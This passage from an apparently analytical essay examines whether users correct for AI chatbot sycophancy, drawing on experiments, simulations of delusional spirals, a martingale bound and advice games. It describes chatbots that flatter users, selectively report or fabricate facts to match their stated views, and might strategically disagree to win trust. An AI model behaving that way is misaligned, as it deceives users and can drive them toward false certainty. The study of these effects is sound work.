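The credulous users' choices converge even though they believe exactly what the assistant tells them. They started 2 points apart and received messages only 1 point apart, so each heard something more moderate than her own view. With b = 0, the formula becomes w(2β − g), which is negative when β is less than g/2. In this example, the slant would drive credulous users apart only if it exceeded 1.

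So convergence alone does not show that anyone is discounting. An assistant that gives an answer halfway between its evidence and the user's opinion still moves a trusting user in the right direction, but not far enough. More convergence is not always better, either. The anticipating users converge most because they overcorrect, and they end up closer together than the assistant's evidence justifies.

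One of the published conversations illustrates how little suspicion is needed. A participant was leaning toward signing up for many paid counting jobs. In its first reply, the baseline chatbot agreed that this could raise the participant's earnings, but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect. It later repeated the warning several times, and the participant signed up for 10 of a possible 20 jobs. Anyone who took this advice at face value would have become more cautious.

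The weaker effect of the more sycophantic chatbot doesn't show whether users correct for sycophancy on average either, because an unexpected increase in slant moves credulous and discounting users equally, as in the fasting example. It does count against the view, held by about a tenth of the experts, that obvious flattery would backfire and make people rethink. If that were true, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence than the baseline.

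The model can fit the two main results with either kind of user. The values below solve the formula using the original gap of 1.03 and assuming that the slant in the advice roughly doubled from one chatbot to the other, as the slant in the arguments did. They are not estimates from the paper.

| | Weight on advice (w) | Slant of baseline | Slant of more sycophantic version | Slant users expect | Change with baseline | Change with more sycophantic version |
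|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous users | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Discounting users | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.42 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Credulous users who rely heavily on mildly slanted advice make the same choices, on average, as discounting users who rely less on more slanted advice. To tell the two groups apart, the researchers would have needed to know how much weight people gave the advice, or what the chatbot would have recommended to someone with no leaning. They could also have asked participants how much slant they expected, but they don't report doing so.

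### Looking for signs of discounting in the data

Comparing frequent and infrequent users seems to offer a way around this problem, since experience should affect what people expect. But if the two groups differ only in the slant they expect, b, the model predicts that the difference in their convergence is 2w times the difference in b. This doesn't depend on the actual slant, β, so frequent users should have the same advantage with both chatbots.

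With the baseline chatbot, frequent users converged 0.22 standard deviations more than infrequent users. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations, and it disappeared when Conlon and Schwardmann adjusted for differences between tasks and between people.

Greater trust in AI explains this pattern better. If frequent users give advice more weight, their w is higher, and w multiplies everything in the brackets. A higher w considerably increases convergence with the baseline chatbot, which pulled people together, but makes almost no difference with the more sycophantic one, whose pull was close to zero. Frequent users also rated the conversations as more useful, by 0.43 standard deviations. The estimates are imprecise, so frequent users may have learned to discount as well, but their greater convergence is weak evidence that they did.

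Another comparison in the paper looks more promising, though the paper doesn't use it in its argument about discounting. Even the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.12 standard deviations among the 834 participants who used AI for advice on personal decisions, but it widened the gap by 0.08 among the rest. A difference in trust can't easily explain changes in opposite directions, because w affects their size but not their sign. People who take personal questions to an assistant may have seen more flattery and come to expect it. But this is one of several subgroup comparisons, and the widening of 0.08 could be due to chance.

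The confidence ratings support the opposite view. The more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices about the same as they would have been without advice, but it made people on each side surer that they were right. In the 23 tasks without a correct answer, it also raised participants' certainty about their decisions more than the baseline chatbot did. If these people were discounting the advice, they were correcting for the usual level of sycophancy and did not notice that this chatbot was more sycophantic than usual. They also did not become significantly better at resisting it over the ten tasks, perhaps because they lacked feedback.

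Users who thought about why the chatbot chose its arguments might also have given extra weight to those against their own leaning. Such arguments should count for more from an assistant that prefers to agree, just as a car salesman's mention of a fault should count for more than his praise of the engine. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this extra weight. Each supporting argument was associated with a gap 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each opposing argument with a gap 0.24 standard deviations narrower. These are correlations within conversations. The user in their model, who subtracts a fixed amount, would also weigh the two kinds equally, so the result is consistent with a fixed subtraction but isn't evidence of anything more sophisticated.

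Participants' slight dislike of the more sycophantic chatbot is similarly ambiguous. They may have recognized its flattery, or they may only have noticed that it was less helpful. It mentioned fewer facts than the baseline chatbot and, in tasks with a right answer, gave that answer less often.

The experiment therefore supports this view's claim about outcomes much better than its claim about how users reason. In a wide range of short economic decisions, an assistant about as sycophantic as today's did not push people toward extremes, and where there was a right answer, it brought them closer to it. It remains open whether they corrected for its slant or simply benefited from advice that was only moderately slanted. This matters because users who take advice at face value would lose this protection if the slant grew larger than half the gap between them, while users who discount the advice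 could keep it by learning to expect more slant.

### Vigilance toward advisers with something to gain

Psychologists have independent reasons to expect some discounting. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Their reasoning is partly evolutionary. Speakers can often gain by misleading listeners, so communication could hardly have remained worthwhile for listeners who believed everything.

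Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk without fear of collision, but they monitor where others are heading, mostly without being aware of it, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. A user who chats happily with an assistant could be vigilant in the same way.

Part of this vigilance is judging whether an informant is competent and benevolent, meaning that she wants to share what she knows. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before, and by age four children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. If people discount the advice of someone with a stake in it by noticing her motives, most adults have had decades of practice.

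Some psychologists think people believe a statement first and doubt it only later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people invented facts about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had accepted everything by default. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. The effect disappeared in a later experiment that used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

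Vigilance also applies to content, but this kind of vigilance is less effective against sycophancy than against other kinds of slant. According to Sperber and colleagues, listeners check new information against the beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it. When they find a contradiction, they consider whether to doubt the speaker or change their minds. Advice that agrees with the user's beliefs passes this check whether or not it is true. This may be why participants in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw bias in the chatbot that questioned them but not in the one that validated them. Users therefore have to rely mostly on their beliefs about the source to protect themselves against sycophancy.

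Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how a rational listener would take a speaker's motives into account. In the later version of the model, the speaker values a weighted mix of the listener's reward and his own:

speaker's value = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The weight λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 if he cares only about himself to 1 if he cares only about the listener. The speaker chooses his words as if the listener would take them at face value. The actual listener knows this and considers how likely he would have been to give the same advice if it were bad for her. She reasons exactly one step further than a credulous listener, so she is another version of the discounting user.

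For example, suppose half of all credit cards would suit you better than the alternatives. A stranger always recommends these cards, but he also recommends 20 percent of the unsuitable ones by mistake. His recommendation then raises the probability that a card suits you from 50 to 83 percent. Now suppose he receives $1,000 for each customer and so recommends 90 percent of the unsuitable cards. His recommendation then raises the probability only to 53 percent, because the bonus would probably have led him to recommend the card even if it didn't suit you.

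*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tests the model in two experiments. In one, 626 Americans judged recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medical treatment. In the credit card scenario, participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended the card and would receive either no bonus or one of $10, $100 or $1,000. The larger the bonus, the less participants believed the card was the better choice. The bonus mattered less when the adviser cared about them. Average answers for the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus closely matched the model's predictions, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 in the three scenarios.

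A much simpler rule, which subtracts the size of the incentive from how kind the adviser seems, did about as well. The second experiment, with 555 people, separated the rule from the model by giving the adviser and listener a shared interest. In the credit card scenario, they would split the bonus equally. Under the simple rule, listeners should still trust the adviser less as the bonus grows, but participants trusted the adviser more, as the model predicts. The model's correlation with average answers was 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's correlations were negative. People might still be switching between simple rules to suit the situation, but either way they adjusted in the right direction to what the adviser stood to gain.

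Watson and Morgan found similar evidence with real advisers in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, in which pairs of players answered the same questions online. When the players had an incentive to compete, they gave less honest advice and were less influenced by the advice they received. Laboratory studies commonly find that people rely on others' information less than they should, which is the "underuse" in the title. If that habit carried over to AI, it would protect users from slant, but they would also ignore some good advice.

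It is less clear that users apply this ability to assistants. The credit card experiment stated the size of the bonus and had each participant judge all four sizes, which draws attention to the adviser's motive. Participants in the second experiment also received an explanation of how the incentives were linked, and the researchers excluded 83 people who didn't understand it. An assistant doesn't tell users that its training rewarded agreement, and it earns no commission that they could picture. Correcting for sycophancy on average also requires users to discount advice by the right amount, and the vignettes can't show whether people do this because they had no correct answer.

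The evidence for vigilance also seems to show only one step of strategic reasoning. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in language models, cites a 2026 finding by Fang and colleagues that human listeners are not on guard against speakers who exploit the way listeners reason about them. An anticipating user would be on guard against such speakers.

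## The view that deeper reasoning cannot fully protect users

A user can correct for sycophancy perfectly on average and still leave a particular conversation certain of something false. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a user who knows the average slant is unbiased on average, but a few users could still be badly wrong. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum (2026) built a model to find out how many such users to expect. They wanted to explain "AI psychosis", in which users become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) recounts the widely cited case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

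To test whether such cases could occur without careless thinking, Chandra and colleagues simulated users who draw perfect conclusions from what they know. They varied whether these users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic.

### How a simulated conversation works

The user is trying to decide between two possibilities, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In the simulations the first is true, and she starts out thinking that each is equally likely. Every round of conversation has four steps:

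1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing toward the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever report most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
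4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate π measures how often the chatbot slants its replies, unlike β, which measured how far it slants them. As a rough guide to real models, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Fanous and colleagues that puts π between 50 and 70 percent.

They tested two kinds of sycophantic chatbot. Suppose one headline reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and another reports that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user says she is worried about vaccines, a selective chatbot, which can report only true facts, mentions the allergic reaction. A fabricating chatbot might do the same, or it might falsely claim that the study found a link. Neither is designed to promote a particular belief, so if she says in the next round that vaccines are probably safe, the chatbot will support that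 instead.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became at least 99 percent confident of the falsehood. They call this a catastrophic delusional spiral; a plainer name is "false certainty". They chose the settings arbitrarily but report that the pattern of results does not depend strongly on them.

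The model also has its own ladder of reasoning, which counts chatbots and users together:

| Level in the model | Who is on it | Level if only users count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An impartial chatbot | |
| 1 | A user who believes that the chatbot is impartial | Level 0, credulous |
| 2 | A chatbot that validates the credulous user | |
| 3 | A user who knows that the chatbot may be doing this | Level 1, discounting |

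The most sophisticated user in the model is thus a discounting user, one step above a credulous one. She starts out treating every value of π, the chatbot's level of sycophancy, as equally likely and learns about it during the conversation, whereas the user who subtracts a fixed β knows it in advance.

### What happens to credulous users

A credulous user multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) when she hears a fact that points toward it, and divides them by 1.5 when she hears one that points toward the truth. Starting from even odds, she reaches false certainty once she has heard 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it, since 1.5^12 is about 130 and 1.5^11 is only about 86.

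Even an impartial chatbot will occasionally lead her there through a run of unrepresentative facts. The chance that this ever happens is (2/3)^12, or 0.77 percent, and the chance that it happens within 100 rounds is about 0.7 percent.

With a fabricating chatbot, the rate of false certainty was significantly higher than this rate at every value of π above zero, and it reached one half at π = 1. At π = 1, the chatbot agrees with everything the user says, so its replies don't depend on the truth. She tends to become certain of whichever view she happens to state in the first few rounds, and that is equally likely to be either of the two views.

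Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made random claims without regard to the user's opinion. It too led some credulous users to false certainty, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at the same rate of fabrication. Feedback between user and chatbot explains the difference. A random false claim may mislead a user, but her new opinion doesn't make the chatbot's next false claim more likely to agree with her.

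Restricting the chatbot to true facts considerably lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate still rose with π, and even π = 0.1 produced a significant increase. A calculation from the model with the same settings gives a rate of about 15 percent at π = 1, compared with 50 percent for the fabricating chatbot.

True facts can mislead her this badly because the chatbot has two to choose from. When vaccines are safe, each fact has a 40 percent chance of suggesting that they are dangerous, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the two does. A credulous user who keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous therefore hears a supporting fact with probability 0.4 + 0.24π. Once π passes about 0.42, more than half of what she hears supports the falsehood, and a longer conversation tends to make her more certain of it. With a fabricating chatbot, the probability is 0.4 + 0.6π, so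 π only has to pass 1/6.

### What happens to discounting users

Discounting users did far better. Chandra and colleagues found that, on average, these users learned how sycophantic their chatbot was. When π was high, they concluded that the chatbot was unreliable, gave its reports little weight, and stayed near their initial 50 percent. When π was low, they recognized that it was often informative and became more confident of the truth.

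A few users still reached false certainty. With a fabricating chatbot, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and it declined from 0.6 onward. With a selective chatbot, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial one from π = 0.2 onward, and it was also higher than with the fabricating chatbot. The vertical scales on the charts of these results are marked up to 1.5 percent, compared with 60 percent on the charts for credulous users.

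Konigsberg wrote his own version of the simulation, with conversations half as long, and counted only users who were still certain of the falsehood at the end. Among credulous users with a fabricating chatbot, 44.5 percent were still certain when π was 0.8, and 50.6 percent when π was 1. Among discounting users, the rate stayed below 0.2 percent at every value of π. He ran at most 1,500 conversations per setting for discounting users, so that rate represents three simulated users or fewer, which is too few to confirm that moderate sycophancy is the most dangerous kind.

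### Why moderate sycophancy and selected facts are hard to detect

A discounting user detects sycophancy by noticing that the chatbot agrees with her too often. The table, calculated from the model's settings, shows how often each chatbot would agree with what she has just said.

| Chatbot | Agrees when she states the truth | Agrees when she states the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 40% |
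| Selective, π = 0.5 | 72% | 52% |
| Selective, π = 1 | 84% | 64% |
| Fabricating, π = 0.5 | 80% | 70% |
| Fabricating, π = 1 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a user has come to believe that vaccines are dangerous and says so in every round. If she were right, an impartial chatbot would agree with her 60 percent of the time. A fabricating chatbot with π = 1/3 would also agree 60 percent of the time even though she is wrong, so its replies would look exactly like honest confirmation. At π = 0.8, it would agree 88 percent of the time. An impartial chatbot would hardly ever agree that often over a long conversation, so she would realize that something was wrong.

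A selective chatbot's sycophancy is never this easy to detect. Even at π = 1, it agrees with the user's false statement only 64 percent of the time, barely more than an impartial chatbot would if the statement were true. These figures support Chandra and colleagues' suspicion that selecting facts leaves a fainter statistical trace than fabricating them. When π was 0.8 or more, random fabrication misled discounting users at least as often as sycophantic fabrication did, because random claims show no suspicious pattern of agreement.

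The simulated user could settle the matter by saying that vaccines are safe. If vaccines really were dangerous and the chatbot impartial, it would agree only 40 percent of the time, whereas the fabricating chatbot with π = 1/3 would agree 73 percent of the time. But she can't choose to run this test, because she only says what she believes at the moment. Early on she states both views and learns quickly, but the surer she becomes of one view, the less often she states the other, so she loses the evidence that would have corrected her.

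### Persuading someone who knows your motives

Economists had already shown that a source with a motive can influence a perfect reasoner who knows that motive. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but he must by law report the full result.

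If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for 3 in 7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

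When the result points to guilt, the judge knows the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of 100 defendants, although she knows only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdict is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

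Her beliefs are unbiased on average. In 60 of 100 cases she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of guilt, and in the other 40 she thinks there is none, which averages to the 30 percent she started with. Bayes' rule fixes this average, but the prosecutor can still choose how her beliefs are spread around it, and he puts as many as possible exactly at the threshold for conviction.

Chandra and colleagues' model only loosely resembles Bayesian persuasion, though Konigsberg describes it as an application of it. In the standard example of Bayesian persuasion, the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor's investigation works, while the discounting user has to estimate π as she goes along. The prosecutor also commits to the investigation before he knows its result, whereas a selective chatbot sees the facts before deciding which to leave out. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* has a somewhat closer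 example, in which a central bank's report is official with some probability and otherwise carries whatever message a political leader chooses. The firm reading the report doesn't know which kind it has, just as the user doesn't know which replies are sycophantic.

A bigger difference is that the chatbot has no fixed aim. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, while the chatbot supports whatever the user has just said. This makes the chatbot less dangerous than the prosecutor to credulous users. A chatbot that always fabricated evidence for the falsehood would convince all of them in 12 rounds, but one that always agrees with them leaves about half believing the truth.

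The comparison with the prosecutor is still useful because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit in this way gains at least as much as it would in any other communication game with the same preferences. The most effective prosecutor therefore gives an idea of the worst a source can do to someone who understands how it works.

### How much protection one step of reasoning gives

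The worst case is quite mild. Suppose the user has the right model of the chatbot, including the right prior over π. Write O for her current odds on the false claim, and r for a possible reply. If the claim were true, she would expect the reply r with probability p(r | claim true), and if it were false, with probability p(r | claim false). Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two. Since the claim is in fact false, replies arrive with the second set of probabilities, and her expected odds after the next reply are

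Σ p(r | claim false) × O × p(r | claim true) / p(r | claim false) = O × Σ p(r | claim true) = O

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. Her odds on the falsehood may rise or fall, but their average stays the same. Such a quantity is called a martingale, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same proof for a statistical test. The user's own statements don't change the result, because she chooses them based on her beliefs and they contain no new information about vaccines.

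An impartial chatbot provides a simple check. It multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by 2/3 with probability 0.6, so the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1.

Ville's inequality then limits how often she can go badly wrong. If a martingale can't be negative and starts at O₀, the probability that it ever reaches u is at most O₀/u. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt. If he stops as soon as he has $99, he can succeed at most 1 time in 99, because otherwise he would make money on average from a fair game.

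Confidence of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1, so a discounting user who starts from even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance (about 1.01 percent) of ever becoming that confident in a falsehood, however long the conversation lasts. This limit does not apply to a credulous user, because her model of the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot always fabricates, her odds on the falsehood rise from 1 to an expected 1.083 in the first round (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2/3).

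The true figure is usually a little below the limit. De la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, derive a formula for the difference, part of which comes from overshooting. For example, a credulous user's odds with an impartial chatbot jump from 86 to 130 without stopping at 99, so her chance of false certainty is 1 in 130 rather than 1 in 99. But *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice. No general argument could improve on it, because a persuader like the prosecutor could reach the limit exactly by always declaring vaccines dangerous when they are, and doing so 1 time in 99 when they are not.

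If a user is unsure about π, the limit applies to the rate averaged over her prior. The rate can exceed the limit at some values of π if it is lower at others. This fits Chandra and colleagues' charts, where the rates for discounting users with a fabricating chatbot rise at moderate values of π and fall at high ones, on a scale marked up to 1.5 percent. If all the false certainty came from chatbots with π below 0.5, the average rate among them could be at most 2 in 99.

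The protection weakens gradually if her prior is wrong. Suppose she considers every value of π equally likely, but the values for real chatbots are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. Her prior gives that range only 40 percent probability, so the limit rises by a factor of 2.5, to about 2.5 percent. Her starting opinion has a larger effect. If she starts out 80 percent sure of the falsehood, her starting odds are 4 to 1, so her limit is 4 in 99. If she starts out giving it a 10 percent chance, her limit is about 1 in 900.

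Chandra and colleagues emphasize that even small increases can be dangerous at scale, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people. But part of the risk would remain even with a perfectly honest source, because a well-calibrated person who is 99 percent sure is still wrong 1 percent of the time. The harm from sycophancy is only the harm beyond what an impartial chatbot would cause, and in these simulations that excess is around a percentage point or less for discounting users. The paper correctly concludes that knowing about sycophancy won't eliminate false certainty, but its results also show that a single step of reasoning removes nearly all of it.

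### Protected but uninformed

A user who discounts a chatbot's advice can avoid false certainty and still learn almost nothing, because discounting removes the slant but doesn't recover the missing information. With a highly sycophantic chatbot, she ends up about where she began, at 50 percent, whereas an impartial one would probably have led her to the truth.

Konigsberg argues that this failure spreads to other people. In his simulation, each user talked to a chatbot and then spent ten rounds talking to a friend who trusted her. When the chatbot was fully sycophantic and the user credulous, the friend's confidence in the truth ended 11.4 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been impartial. When the user discounted what the chatbot said, it still ended 9.8 points lower. Konigsberg concludes that vigilant users protect themselves but hardly protect anyone else. He argues that this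 is because their beliefs sound moderate, so their friends don't notice the distortion.

But the friend in his simulation treats every report as honest and never considers whether it sounds reasonable, so this can't have produced the result. There is a simpler explanation. A discounting user who has learned nothing has nothing useful to pass on, so her friend remains uncertain. Credulous users pass on the truth and the falsehood about equally often, which gives nearly the same average. However, their friends are often misled, while the friends of discounting users are mostly left uninformed. Sycophancy does cause a real loss of information, but calling that loss contagion is misleading.

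### From simulated users to real ones

Chandra and colleagues tested no human subjects. They reason that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, nobody should blame delusional spirals on lazy or irrational thinking. Konigsberg takes it as certain that real people are vulnerable too, since the ideal user has every advantage over them. This doesn't follow, because a stubborn person who ignores everything a chatbot says will never be talked into a false belief by it, though she won't learn anything from it either. The common habit of giving advice too little weight would also slow a spiral, while other human traits would speed it up. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model, adds a love of flattery and describes opinions that can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional.

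Real conversations provide some evidence for the feedback that drives the model. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed about 390,000 messages from conversations that involved delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages and users in 15.3 percent of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fit the data much better than one without the chatbots' influence on users. But Moore and colleagues, who describe the conversations in more detail, collected them from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Such a sample can't show how common spirals are or whether the people in them ever wondered why the chatbot agreed.

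The model also makes the discounting user's task easy, because the chatbot does not adapt to her. Even when talking to her, it chooses the reply that would most please a credulous user, as she expects. A chatbot rewarded in training for satisfying discounting users might instead disagree on minor points so that she would trust its agreement on the point she cared about. The company in Cheng and Reshidi's model does adapt to its users.

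The limit of 1 in 99 would also hold against an adaptive chatbot if the user had the right model of it. If she expected the simpler kind, she would have no guarantee and would need to reason like an anticipating user, which Chandra and colleagues did not simulate. Their results therefore show that one step of reasoning is not quite enough against a chatbot that doesn't account for it, but not that deeper reasoning fails to protect people. The mathematics suggests that extra steps help only if they give the user a more accurate picture of the assistant she is using.

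## How deeply people reason about advisers in laboratory games

Chandra and colleagues built their simulated users to take one step of reasoning. To find out how many steps real people take, economists have them play advice games for money. The receiver in these games usually knows exactly what the sender would gain by misleading her. Users of AI assistants don't have this information, so the games probably overstate how carefully they think about an assistant's motives.

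### Receivers who know the adviser's motive

In Cai and Wang's number game, the sender wants the receiver to choose a number that is a fixed amount above the true one. Most of the players were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A table on the screen showed what both players would earn from any choice. Players changed partners every round, took roles at random, and saw the true number afterward.

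The table below shows how closely numbers, messages and choices matched. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The figures in brackets are what theory predicts if all players reason perfectly and share as much information as they can.

| Gap | True number and message | Message and choice | True number and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 (1) | 0.97 (1) | 0.88 (1) |
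| 1.2 | 0.90 (0.75) | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.83 (0.87) |
| 2 | 0.73 (0.50) | 0.79 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.71) |
| 4 | 0.39 (0) | 0.54 (0) | 0.21 (0) |

The players understood the basic situation, since senders revealed less and receivers relied on them less as the gap widened. But with a gap of 4, the players still exchanged some information, while perfect reasoners would exchange none. This is called overcommunication, which means that senders reveal more and receivers trust more than equilibrium theory predicts.

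The messages carried real information, so receivers were right to rely on them somewhat, and overcommunication doesn't necessarily mean that receivers were gullible. Results from the 580 rounds with a gap of 4 show whether they relied on the messages too much.

| Message | Times sent | Average true number | Receivers' average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
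| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Across all these rounds, messages overstated the true number by an average of 2.2 points, and receivers chose an average of 1.6 points below the message, removing about 70 percent of the overstatement. Receivers did worst when the message was 5. A sender who saw a 1 and expected to be believed would add the gap and report 5, and the true number was 1 in 44 percent of these cases.

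Receivers corrected for most of the slant in the messages, but they still earned an average of only 65.8 points a round. They would have earned about 72 by ignoring every message and choosing 5, the middle number. Their choices were slightly too trusting and often erratic.

### Believers, inverters and higher types

To estimate levels, Cai and Wang had 32 people play 31 rounds with a gap of 4, so that each person was the receiver about 15 times. They worked out how a receiver at each level would respond to each message. They assigned a player to a type if the player's choices came within 1 of that type's at least 60 percent of the time. The last column of the table shows what each type would have earned against the senders in the experiment.

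| Receiver type | Choices after messages 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | Players | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer (level 0) | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3 | 58.2 |
| Inverter (level 1) | 1, 1, 1, 3, 7 | 3 | 71.9 |
| Level 2 or equilibrium | 5 every time | 11 | 71.6 |
| Sophisticated | 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 9 | 76.6 |
| Unclassified | No clear pattern | 6 | |

An inverter allows for the gap by subtracting 4 from a message of 5 or 7. After a 9 she chooses 7, because a sender who adds 4 but can't go above 9 would send 9 whether the number was 5, 7 or 9. A level 2 receiver expects the sender to have allowed for the subtraction by always sending 9, so she learns nothing from the message and chooses the middle number. A sophisticated receiver gives the best response to the actual mixture of senders.

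The clearest result is that believers were rare. There were only 3 among the 32 players, and there would be only 9 even if all the unclassified players were believers. The other 23 allowed for the slant in some way.

The number of steps those 23 took is much harder to determine. Someone who always chooses 5 may have reasoned two steps ahead, or may simply have decided that senders are unreliable and ignored them. Inverters are also hard to distinguish from the higher types. All three fit a higher type equally well, and were classed as inverters because Cai and Wang assigned ties to the lower type.

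Because players switched roles, the classification also covers their behavior as senders. Two of the three believers were the only players who consistently told the truth, and they may have expected others to do the same. The third usually sent a 9 whatever the true number was, but still tended to believe other people's messages. Evidently, someone can understand how to exploit trust without suspecting that others are doing so.

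Playing more rounds didn't make receivers less gullible. The correlation between messages and choices was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six, and receivers' earnings showed no upward trend. Cai and Wang contrast this with an experiment by Blume and colleagues (2001) in which receivers did become less gullible over 60 rounds. Players in that experiment met each opponent about ten times and saw a summary of how other pairs had done. An assistant's user gets less feedback than the players in either experiment.

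Cai and Wang also considered whether receivers were simply deferring to someone better informed. In another session, they gave senders information that was wrong in about one round in ten, and told receivers so. With a gap of 4, the correlation between messages and choices was 0.46, still well above the predicted 0. The sender's expertise therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the trust.

### The same people in a simpler game

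Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) ran a similar game with the numbers 1 to 5 and gaps of 0, 1 or 2, and tracked the senders' eye movements. Senders looked at the payoffs in a way consistent with the level-k model.

*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) repeated this game with 118 students in Taiwan, without tracking their eyes. With a gap of 2, which again should have made messages worthless, the correlation between messages and choices was 0.50, close to the 0.54 that Cai and Wang found. Hsieh and Wang estimated levels only for the 59 senders, placing 14 percent at level 0, 39 percent at level 1 and 47 percent at level 2 or higher.

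The students then played a simpler version with the numbers 1 to 3 and a gap that was usually 1, and the share of senders at level 2 rose to 63 percent. Between the two games, 35 of the 59 senders stayed at the same level, 18 moved up and 6 moved down. About 24 would have stayed at the same level by chance, so a person's level in one game only moderately predicted their level in the other.

Hsieh and Wang suggest that players reasoned further in the simpler game because they expected their opponents to understand it better. But everyone played the simpler game second, so practice may also have contributed.

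Receivers did well in this version. When the gap was 1 and the message was 3, 18 percent of their choices matched the message, 67 percent were one lower and 15 percent were two lower. Across all messages with that gap, senders overstated the number by an average of 0.64 points and receivers subtracted 0.74, slightly more than the slant. However, the middle number is 2, so this game also can't show whether a receiver who chose 2 after a message of 3 subtracted 1 or ignored the message.

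These two experiments suggest that people who know an adviser's motive remove between 70 and slightly more than 100 percent of the average slant. Such averages can come from a mixture of people who remove none of the slant and others who remove too much.

### Limited reasoning or a taste for honesty

Overcommunication might come from some people's dislike of lying rather than from their level of reasoning. Receivers who expect this dislike have good reason to trust messages. Gneezy (2005) found that people were less willing to do something selfish if it required a lie than if they could produce the same outcome for everyone without lying. A receiver who trusts people for this reason wouldn't necessarily trust a chatbot for the same reason.

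Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations. In one of their games, the sender learns whether a color is blue or green and tells the receiver that it is blue, that it is green, or that it could be either. The receiver can bet on blue, bet on green or play safe. She earns 80 points for a correct bet, 10 for a wrong one and 50 for playing safe.

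When the color is blue, both players want the receiver to bet on blue. When it is green, the sender gets 10 points for telling the truth and 30 for claiming it is blue, if the receiver believes the message. A perfect reasoner would therefore distrust the message and play safe every time.

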